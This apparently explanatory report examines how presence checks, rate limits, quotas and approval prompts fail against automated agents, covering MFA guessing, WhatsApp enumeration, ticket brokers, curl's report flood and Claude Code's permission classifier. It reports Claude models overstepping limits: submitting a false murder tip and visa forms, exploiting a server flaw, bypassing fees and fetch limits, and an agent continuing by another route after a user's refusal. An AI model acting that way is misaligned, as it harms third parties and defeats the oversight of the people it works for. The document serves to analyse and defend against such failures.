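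Liveness detection is designed to catch a fake held up to the camera. It may not help if the images didn't come from the camera, so NIST also advises services to check that the sensor and its device are genuine. NIST prefers biometric comparison to happen on the user's own device, because the risk of large-scale attacks is greater with a central system.

NIST requires that a biometric system wrongly accept at most one in 10,000 people who make no effort to look like the owner, in every demographic group. For deliberate fakes, it recommends only that the system accept fewer than 7% in testing. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a fake that has failed once will probably fail again, but the calculation still shows why it is important to limit the number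 of attempts.

With liveness detection in place, NIST allows ten consecutive failures, then requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to 100 attempts in all. The 90 delayed attempts would take at least 45 minutes. Most people would give up long before then, but a program could keep going, so the cap provides nearly all the protection against programs. Organisations can set a lower cap. An attacker also needs the owner's phone or key, since a face is never enough on its own.

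A face check on those terms *holds with a changed setting* by the audit's standard. It shows that a particular person was in front of the camera for a moment, but the owner can look into the camera when an agent asks and then leave the agent to work unsupervised. NIST also requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative, which an auditor has to judge too.

### A laptop at a home address

Employers often infer a remote employee's location from the location of the company laptop. They post the laptop to a home address, see it connect from the right country and assume the employee is sitting at it.

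In July 2025 a US federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as US residents. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman received the companies' laptops and kept many of them running at home, so that the work appeared to come from the United States. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Other people ran similar operations, and in June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

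The laptops in Chapman's house were in the United States, as the employers believed, but the people using them were abroad. Although the scheme relied on human workers rather than AI, an employer who can't tell whether a laptop's user is in Arizona or Asia probably can't tell whether the user is a person or an AI agent either.

Requiring a touch on a security key would not show who is working, because whoever is looking after the laptop can touch the key. The laptop's location therefore doesn't show who is working either. An employer could require new staff to collect the laptop in person and show an identity document. This would establish who collected it, but someone else could be using it a month later.

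### A police form with no person behind the tip

Some forms have little or no check on who submits them, because their designers assumed that only a person with a reason would fill them in. In July 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases.

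The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam label had kept the tip from reaching investigators, though it is unclear whether software or a person applied the label, or why.

A tip line is difficult to protect with a presence check, because a frightened witness may not want to show their face or give their name. It can normally rely on the effort involved to limit false tips, since few people will take the trouble to invent evidence about a stranger's murder. But a model told to find something to do on a web page needs no motive to invent it. It is probably better to check tips before anyone acts on them, as the spam label in effect did.

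An Anthropic test model submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the US State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to an official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. The form accepted the applications because it was open to everyone.

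Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), groups the cases into four categories. One is submitting sensitive forms. In the other three, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

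Most people who are asked to pay for access either pay or give up, so a site can get by for years with a fee it enforces badly. An agent that treats the fee as an obstacle to get around exposes the weak enforcement. The site can fix this by having its server withhold the data until someone has paid.

Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report is the company's own account and gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how often such cases occur. The cases show that an agent can send false information to a public body without being asked to deceive anyone.

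Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Switching off access keeps Anthropic's tests away from other people's websites, but it does not cover the agents that customers run. White House officials have told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, though Curi and colleagues note that the officials did not say how they would enforce this. A duty to report also does little about incidents that a company has not yet noticed. Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late September, according to the officials' statement, after most of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case had passed.

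### What the checks still stop, and whom they shut out

Presence checks still stop much crude abuse. A script that posts the same advertisement on every form it finds will usually fail a simple puzzle, and its owner may not earn enough from each post to pay a solver. More serious attackers treat the check as a running cost. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used both solver services and disguised network addresses. A small website with little worth stealing can reasonably keep its captcha, as long as its staff don't rely on it to prove that a person is present.

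Stricter checks also cause more honest visitors to fail. If people pass a puzzle 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, 3,000 of 10,000 honest visitors will fail on their first attempt. Some groups will fail more often than others. Chong warns that tasks that are hard for AI can also be unsuitable for young, elderly and disabled people. Listening tests with overlapping voices are harder for anyone working in a second language. A site can offer these visitors an easier alternative, but bots can then use it too.

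Blocking every agent would also shut out people with good reasons to use one. A blind person may ask an agent to fill in a form because the site hasn't made it work properly with a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud. A site that wants to admit such agents needs a way to recognise them, such as signed identification, because a check that scores visitors for unusual behaviour may well reject them.

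### Proof of personhood

In a proof-of-personhood scheme, an issuer checks once that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives them a digital credential. The person can later show a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. These schemes try to avoid testing ability or behaviour.

Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for such a scheme. Each person gets at most one credential from an issuer, and nobody can link a person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together. One way to meet the second requirement is for the holder's device to calculate a separate pseudonym for each site from a secret number:

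pseudonym = *f*(secret, site)

Here *f* is a cryptographic function that nobody can run backwards to find the secret. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse a second account or enforce a ban. The person gets a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites cannot link the pseudonyms.

Such a credential has an advantage over a captcha because improvements in AI don't increase the number of people who can get one. A bot operator who wanted a thousand accounts would have to obtain credentials from a thousand people, since each person has only one per issuer to sell. The operator could still buy them, but each would probably cost much more than a fraction of a cent.

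A proof-of-personhood credential shows that a person enrolled at some point, but not that the person is there now. Chong raises this problem with Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens that websites accept as evidence of a human visitor. People can pass the tokens on to their agents. Proof of personhood therefore *fails* as a check that somebody is at the keyboard, though it could *hold* against one operator posing as many people if few people sell their credentials.

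Privacy is the main objection to these schemes. To prevent anyone from enrolling twice, the issuer has to check each newcomer's identity document or a physical feature against the records of everyone already enrolled. World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises. Even if using the credential reveals nothing, enrolment depends on sensitive data that a person cannot change after a leak. People who lack documents or do not want their eyes scanned may lose access to any service that requires the credential.

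Stopping people from lending their credentials would reduce privacy further. An issuer could attach a name to each credential, making its holder answerable for what their agents did, but Chong points out that named credentials would let someone track holders from site to site. Anonymous credentials avoid that tracking but allow less control over lending. Chong considers the balance between privacy and accountability an unsolved problem.

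## Rate limits and per-person quotas

A website that cannot tell whether a visitor is a person can still restrict how much each visitor does. A rate limit caps how many requests or attempts a service accepts in a given time. A quota is a similar cap that covers a longer period or never resets, such as six concert tickets per customer. Neither requires the service to distinguish programs from people, so both should withstand automation better than a captcha does, but this depends on how high the cap is and what the service counts.

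### The number and the unit

The service keeps a counter for each visitor and adds one for every request. Once the counter reaches *N*, the service refuses further requests, and after a period *W* it sets the counter back to zero. It also has to decide what counts as one visitor. If somebody can appear as *k* separate visitors, the most they can do in time *T* is

requests = *k* × *N* × *T*/*W*

Suppose a service allows 10 requests an hour per session (a single visit, which anyone can end and start again). A program that opens 10,000 sessions can make 100,000 requests an hour. A person could also keep opening new sessions, but few people will start again after every tenth request, so *k* stays close to 1. A limit on something that is easy to replace therefore relies on the effort assumption, even though the limit looks like a purely technical control.

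| What the service counts | What another one costs | Who suffers if the limit is tight |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Nothing | Hardly anyone, since honest users can start again too |
| Network address | Little, because attackers can rent many | People who share an address, as in an office or university |
| Account | An email address or phone number, if the service asks for one | Heavy users |
| Device | The price of a phone, unless software can imitate one | Families and libraries that share a computer |
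| Person | Someone else's documents or cooperation | People without documents, or with reasons to stay anonymous |
| Organisation | Registering a company, or posing as one | Everyone in a large organisation, if one colleague uses up the allowance |

If each new identity costs *c* and allows *N* requests, the limit adds at least *c*/*N* to the price of a request. Lowering *N* or raising *c* increases that price but also causes trouble for honest users.

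A service can also count requests by target instead of by sender. If an attacker invents thousands of senders to reach one account, a counter on that account still records every attempt. This works only when there is a single target. Someone who wants a little information about everybody adds very little to each target's count, so the service has to count by sender to limit them.

### One hundred wrong codes

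NIST's sign-in rules cap wrong guesses at 100 for each authenticator on an account. The cap applies however many sessions or addresses the guesses come from, so an attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code stays at about 0.01%.

When a service sends codes to a phone, issuing a new code must not reset the count of failed guesses, or an attacker could get another 100 guesses by requesting one. Waiting doesn't restore any guesses either, because the owner has to register a disabled authenticator again. A successful sign-in normally does clear the count, so the rule limits guesses between sign-ins, not over the life of the account.

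The main drawback of a limit is that a stranger can use it to lock the owner out. If a site asks for the password first, the stranger needs only the username to use up the 100 allowed attempts. NIST allows services to add measures that make this less likely. It also lets agencies choose a lower limit, but that makes it easier to lock people out.

The cap also protects each account separately. Suppose an attacker has the correct passwords for 10,000 accounts and makes 100 guesses at the second factor on each. The attacker would get into about one account on average, with about a 63% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). No account would exceed its limit, but the service would receive about a million wrong codes, so it should also monitor the total across all accounts.

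### Microsoft's limit on each session

Microsoft's sign-in service had a limit of 10 failed codes, which looked stricter than NIST's, but it counted them per session. Hason (2025) reports in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass* that researchers at Oasis, a security company, could still make a very large number of guesses across sessions. The service also accepted each code for about three minutes, although authenticator apps usually show a new one every 30 seconds.

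At the rate the researchers achieved, they had a 3% chance of guessing a code while it was valid. The chance of at least one success in 24 such rounds is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

and 24 rounds took about 70 minutes. A 3% chance against a million possible codes corresponds to about 30,000 guesses in three minutes. A person typing a code every ten seconds would manage 18, which gives a pace ratio of nearly 1,700. Against somebody guessing by hand, the session limit would have been perfectly adequate.

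SecurityWeek's *Microsoft MFA Bypassed via AuthQuake Attack* notes that the attacker first needed the victim's username and password. A second factor is meant to protect the account even when an attacker has both. The account's owner received no warning. Microsoft put a temporary fix in place in July 2024 and a permanent one on 9 October. The details are confidential, but Hason reports a much stricter limit that takes effect after a number of failures and lasts about half a day.

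A limit that expires is still weaker than one that disables the authenticator. If the expiring limit allowed 100 guesses every 12 hours (an invented figure), a program could make 73,000 in a year and would have about a 7% chance of success. No person would keep guessing for that long, but a program might. An alert to the owner would probably end the attempt much sooner. Hason recommends such alerts for failed codes in particular, because somebody who enters a wrong code has already supplied the right password. Wrong passwords are too common to be worth reporting.

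By the audit's standard, Microsoft's original control *holds with a changed setting*. The company needed only a count that carried over to new sessions, not a new kind of sign-in.

### Counting people instead of requests

WhatsApp had a harder problem because its users need to look one another up. The app can check the phone numbers in a user's address book and show which have WhatsApp accounts. The service therefore has to allow anybody to check whether a given number has an account.

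*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (Gegenhuber, Frenzel et al., 2025), a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, tested whether anything stopped someone from checking every phone number in the world for a WhatsApp account. The researchers generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers and checked them between December 2024 and April 2025. They could check over 100 million an hour and confirmed 3.5 billion accounts. They sent all the queries from one university server through five WhatsApp accounts and did not try to hide. Apart from one temporary ban caused by their own error, nobody blocked them.

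Suppose a person types a number every ten seconds, or 360 an hour (again an invented pace). The pace ratio is 100,000,000/360, or about 280,000, so an hour of the program's work would take that person more than a century of full-time typing. WhatsApp's designers may never have thought of human slowness as a protection, but the limit was so weak that little else kept the directory from being copied.

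Revealing that a number is registered can put its owner at risk. The researchers found active accounts in countries that had banned WhatsApp, such as China and Myanmar, where using it can bring severe penalties. A list of working numbers is also useful to spammers and fraudsters. It remains useful over time, since about half the numbers in a Facebook leak published in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp.

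WhatsApp did have limits. In the University of Vienna's announcement of the study, a WhatsApp vice president said the researchers' technique "surpassed our intended limits" and that the company had found no evidence of malicious use. This is only partly reassuring, because the company had not responded to the researchers' own very conspicuous queries. The researchers first told Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in September 2024 that the interfaces involved had little or no rate limiting. Meta began working closely with them only at the end of August 2025, shortly before they planned to publish, and the researchers confirmed that the fix was effective by early October.

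WhatsApp's repair changed what it counts, and it now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of the user's account. Gegenhuber and colleagues explain that a strict cap on queries would disrupt ordinary use, because apps repeatedly look up the same contacts. WhatsApp makes the estimate from a compact statistical summary, which avoids keeping a full list of every user's lookups, and combines it with machine learning to identify likely scrapers.

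Suppose a user has 500 contacts and their app checks all of them daily. In a year, the app makes 182,500 queries but looks up only 500 different phone numbers, while a scraper could use the same number of queries to look up 182,500. A limit on queries would affect both equally, but a limit of 10,000 different phone numbers would stop the scraper without affecting the user.

With that limit, checking 63 billion numbers would take 6.3 million WhatsApp accounts instead of five. If each account cost a dollar to set up, the attack would cost more than $6 million. The limit would also block a few honest people with very large address books, so WhatsApp would need a way to exempt them.

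### Six tickets per person

Ticket sellers limit purchases so that more fans can get seats, but a broker who wants hundreds of tickets can buy them under many names. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the technical measures sellers use to enforce their posted limits. The law covers events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also forbids anyone to sell tickets that they know, or should know, were obtained this way.

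The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount.

A per-person ticket limit fails when one buyer can use many accounts. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million in little more than a year. The FTC alleges that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six.

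That averages 5.6 tickets per account. Forty-nine accounts could have bought 294 tickets within the limit, so the broker may never have exceeded the limit on any account. The seller meant to limit purchases per person but counted them per account. The FTC alleges that the broker also used thousands of payment card numbers and disguised its network addresses, which would defeat limits based on card numbers or addresses.

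In September 2025 the FTC also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. It alleged that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, an average of 95 tickets per event. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster knew that brokers were exceeding the limits and tolerated it, partly because it collects further fees when brokers resell tickets on its site. These are allegations, but a company that profits when customers break a limit has little reason to enforce it strictly.

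Speed still matters, because popular tickets sell out in minutes and a program can fill in a form faster than a fan. But slowing every buyer to a human pace would not have prevented these purchases, since 49 people could each have bought six tickets by hand. The quota does not limit how many tickets one person can buy as long as an extra account costs far less than the profit on six tickets. A seller could put a name on each ticket and check it at the door, which is much harder to get around but causes queues and penalises fans who fall ill and want to give their ticket to a friend.

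### When writing a report took effort

Many organisations, like the Philadelphia police with their tip line, accept unlimited complaints, applications or reports and rely on the effort of writing them to keep the number down. The open-source project curl shows what can happen when that effort disappears.

Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *Tag Archives*, a collection of his blog posts, that the project started a bug bounty in 2019 to pay people who reported security flaws. The project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the bounty and paid over $100,000 in rewards. For years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

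In 2025 that share fell below 5%. Many of the reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop", with invented functions and crashes that had never happened. Curl was receiving only three or four reports a week in September 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*), but each could occupy several of the seven security team members for hours or days. Sending a false report now took almost no effort, but rejecting one was as much work as ever. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

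Language models alone do not explain why curl suffered so badly. HackerOne, which hosted curl's bounty, found that report numbers for other open-source projects' bounties, including those of Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the explanation. Reports dropped sharply after the bounty ended, but the project moved them to a different website at the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

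The relief had ended by April, when Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported twice as many submissions as in 2025, but with 15% to 16% of them now confirmed as vulnerabilities. Together, these figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

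The false reports have almost disappeared since then, but the volume has kept growing. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. For several days that month about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single automated email. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, the team considered five of them confirmed and almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

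Reports arrive unevenly. One week in November brought only eight, none of them a vulnerability. But in early December the same scanner sent another 25 findings, which the team put off until after its next release. Nineteen vulnerabilities were already waiting to be published with that release, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

The effort of writing a report used to protect curl by keeping out people who had found nothing and by limiting how many real findings arrived at once. Better models have largely restored the first protection, because a model that can find and demonstrate a real bug is less likely to invent one. But they have also increased the number of real findings that arrive at once. The effort of writing therefore *fails* as a control on volume, and checking reports for quality can't replace it.

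### Limiting what comes in

Curl first responded to the volume by accepting no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. It made an exception for customers who pay for support, according to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The pause was a total budget, a cap on what everyone together may send, set to zero for a month. Curl's users bore the risk, since criminals could still exploit any flaws they found in the meantime.

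Nobody can get around a total budget by creating another account, as they can with a quota for each reporter. A total budget also limits the number of reports when many honest people each send one or two. But the people who send the most use it up. If curl accepted only the first five reports each day, a careless scanner could take all five places early in the day and keep out a researcher with an urgent finding. An organisation can reduce that risk by reserving some of the budget for people whose earlier reports were good, although this leaves fewer places for newcomers.

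Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The change increases the capacity for handling reports instead of limiting their number. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, to the disadvantage of users, but sees no way to avoid this. The project also cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to list a genuine one in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it.

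The curl project now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time. This caps unfinished work rather than work per day, so the limit adjusts to the reviewers' pace. A contributor with a fast agent can submit a third change only after the team has dealt with one of the first two. The cap also restricts prolific contributors who write everything by hand. Because it applies per person, it doesn't limit the total, and reviewers may still be overloaded. More than 200 people had contributed code to curl by late November, and at two changes each they could have 400 open at once.

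Another option is to charge reporters a deposit of, say, $20 and refund it if the report is useful. If a share *p* of someone's reports is useful, each report costs them an average of (1 − *p*) × $20. That is $19 for someone whose reports are useful 5% of the time and $2 for someone whose reports are useful 90% of the time. A deposit would have suited curl's problem in 2025 much better than its problem now, because it hardly discourages people who send many accurate reports.

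Stenberg considered a related idea, a small fee for every report, but decided against it for the time being. Collecting money from many countries is complicated, disputed payments make more work, and some people with real findings would stay away. A deposit has the same drawbacks, and reviewers would also have to decide who gets their money back. It would be hardest on students and on people in poorer countries, for whom $20 may be a day's wages.

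Requiring identification that is harder to obtain, such as a checked document or a personhood credential, would help a ticket seller more than it would help curl. Ticket brokers rely on one buyer passing as many, while most of curl's reporters may well be who they claim to be. The requirement would not reduce their number much, and it would exclude researchers who prefer to stay anonymous.

### Charging agents in computation

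A website could also require each agent to do some computation before it gets access. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes using word puzzles for this. Each puzzle hides a word. Every letter has a clue from some field of knowledge, such as astronomy or law, and the first letters of the answers spell the word. A model has to generate a lot of text to solve the puzzle, and providers charge for each word or part of a word.

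The site has to use computing power to create the puzzles, so the proposal depends on solving them taking much more. In the most favourable case, a model needed about 4,900 units of text to create the puzzles for one visit, and the agent's model needed about 46,000 to solve them, a reported ratio of 9.2. The ratio averaged 6.4 for models designed to reason at length and 5.2 for others. Checking an answer takes almost no computing power, because the site only compares two words.

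This is the reverse of a captcha, because agents pass and people mostly don't. In the trial, agents succeeded in all ten attempts, taking between two and a half and five minutes through a web page and under a minute through an API. Of ten attempts by people, two succeeded without internet access and six with it, and they took about 11 minutes. Paying low-wage workers to solve the puzzles therefore looks unattractive. People who visit the site themselves need another way in, such as signing in to an account, which again raises the question of how much an account costs.

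The measurements come from 2025 models, and both the price of text and how much of it a model needs to solve a puzzle have probably changed since. The ratio matters more than the price, but a newer model that solves the puzzles with less text would narrow the gap, unless the site can also create them more cheaply.

The cost also depends on how often the site sets a puzzle. At an invented price of $2 per million units, solving one set costs about 9 cents. If WhatsApp had required a solution at the start of each session, the Vienna researchers would have paid about 46 cents for their five sessions. If it had required one before every lookup, checking 63 billion numbers would have cost nearly $6 billion, but a user with 500 contacts would have had to pay $46 to find their friends. The unit must be chosen as carefully for a price on requests as for a limit. Here, it would make more sense to charge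 for each further thousand different numbers after a free allowance.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generating the puzzles currently costs too much for small websites, and expect large companies to offer them as a service. The scheme also uses extra energy on both sides without producing anything else of value. Small, cheap models would struggle most. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, OpenAI's o3 answered 61% correctly, compared with 4% for a small version of Google's Gemma. Puzzles that a company could solve at little expense might therefore shut out a volunteer running a free model on an old laptop. A site can set easier puzzles, but then a well-funded scraper also spends less.

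## Approval queues and permission prompts

Limiting requests reduces their number but doesn't determine which ones should go ahead. Organisations usually leave that decision to a person. A manager approves payments, a programmer reviews a colleague's code, and the user of an AI agent answers permission prompts by allowing or refusing the agent's next step. In the audit's terms, the approver is a checker. The control depends on requests arriving slowly enough to judge, and on the approver giving the hundredth as much attention as the first.

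Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. Attackers cause it deliberately by sending repeated push prompts at sign-in, but an honest agent can also cause it by asking for approval before every step.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time and information to judge a request, and a real chance to refuse it. Requests also have to be rare enough that the approver notices each one.

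A permission prompt can describe the next step accurately and still leave out information the user needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request doesn't show that the file contains raw rows, so more time to study it wouldn't help.

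They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
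| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts is less certain, because the data are also compatible with no difference between the last two displays. Better information takes longer to read, so at these median times a reviewer could handle about 220 bare prompts an hour but only about 108 with the best display. Even with that display, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, in a session of about 20 minutes where every second request was forbidden. Real approvers see far fewer forbidden requests and work much longer.

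*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases, including some of those 31, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

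A refusal also has to have an effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. A safer system would record what the user was refusing, such as any publication outside the company, and apply the refusal to every approach the agent might try.

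### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge a request properly and can therefore handle 120 an hour (all figures here are invented). If agents send 600 an hour, the reviewer must either leave 480 more waiting every hour or spend only 6 seconds on each. A reviewer who keeps to 30 seconds will have 3,840 requests waiting after an eight-hour day, and clearing them would take another 32 hours.

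Five reviewers could just keep up, but only if the requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. For a single reviewer who spends the same time *t* on every request, with requests arriving at random, the average wait before the review starts is

wait = *t* × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. With *t* at 30 seconds, the wait is 15 seconds for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 2 minutes 15 seconds at 90%, and nearly 5 minutes at 95%. It grows without limit as *ρ* approaches 1. Agents often send requests in bursts, which makes the waits longer still. A team that plans for its reviewers to be fully occupied has therefore planned for a queue.

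A long queue is safe in one respect, since no request goes ahead until somebody approves it. But the agents sit idle in the meantime, and their owners want results. The quickest way for reviewers to shorten the queue is to spend less time on each request, so they are more likely to spend 6 seconds on each than to let the queue grow. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 16 seconds on even the barest prompt and still approved more than half of the forbidden requests.

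### Anthropic's planted command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. Its newer "auto mode" instead sends risky kinds of action to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each one. Anthropic compared the two in a study published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

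The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

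The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The rest of this table follows from these figures and how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

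Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because people caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Asking tired people to review everything a classifier has allowed would therefore add very little.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous command, so people who clicked quickly may account for some of the drop. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the command even near the start. A rest break might bring a reviewer's refusal rate back to 17%, which is still poor.

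Data from real use point the same way. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The contrast shows that users will read and refuse when the decision is larger and its consequences are easier to see. The 97% figure proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Not every rejected plan is dangerous either, since people also reject plans when they prefer a different design.

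Many users had also made the prompts less frequent or switched them off. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### How far the study can be trusted

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and had nothing to lose if a database disappeared. People protecting their own company's data might be more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

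More seriously, the study does not compare how often people and the classifier blocked safe commands. A reviewer who refused every command would score 100% on the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic has published a rate of wrongly blocked actions for the classifier, but it comes from a different dataset, and there is no matching figure for the testers.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The experiment is better evidence than this comparison, because people and the classifier judged the same commands.

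The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these weaknesses to reverse, at least for a stream of routine prompts. It is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who sees three important requests a day and has the facts to judge them.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens with repetition, and researchers had measured it in computer security long before AI agents. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install and rank phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students had to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos. They first passed a quiz on those permissions, and had been told that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

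At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or movement rejected 76%. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, so it doesn't take hundreds of prompts to make people careless.

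Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment in which people clicked through a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. That is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, although the tasks were different. Varying the look of a prompt takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it may not work as well for someone who sees hundreds of prompts a day and has seconds for each.

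People did considerably better in an experiment with fewer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the excessive ones. The published differences imply about 46% for an automatic reviewer. These participants did about as well as the reviewer, but everyday actions such as spending money are easier to understand than shell commands, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which gave participants frequent reason to refuse.

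### Signatures without a review

Professional reviewers with legal duties can fail in the same way, even when no AI agents are involved. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that checked whether each patient's tests were ones the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

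Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

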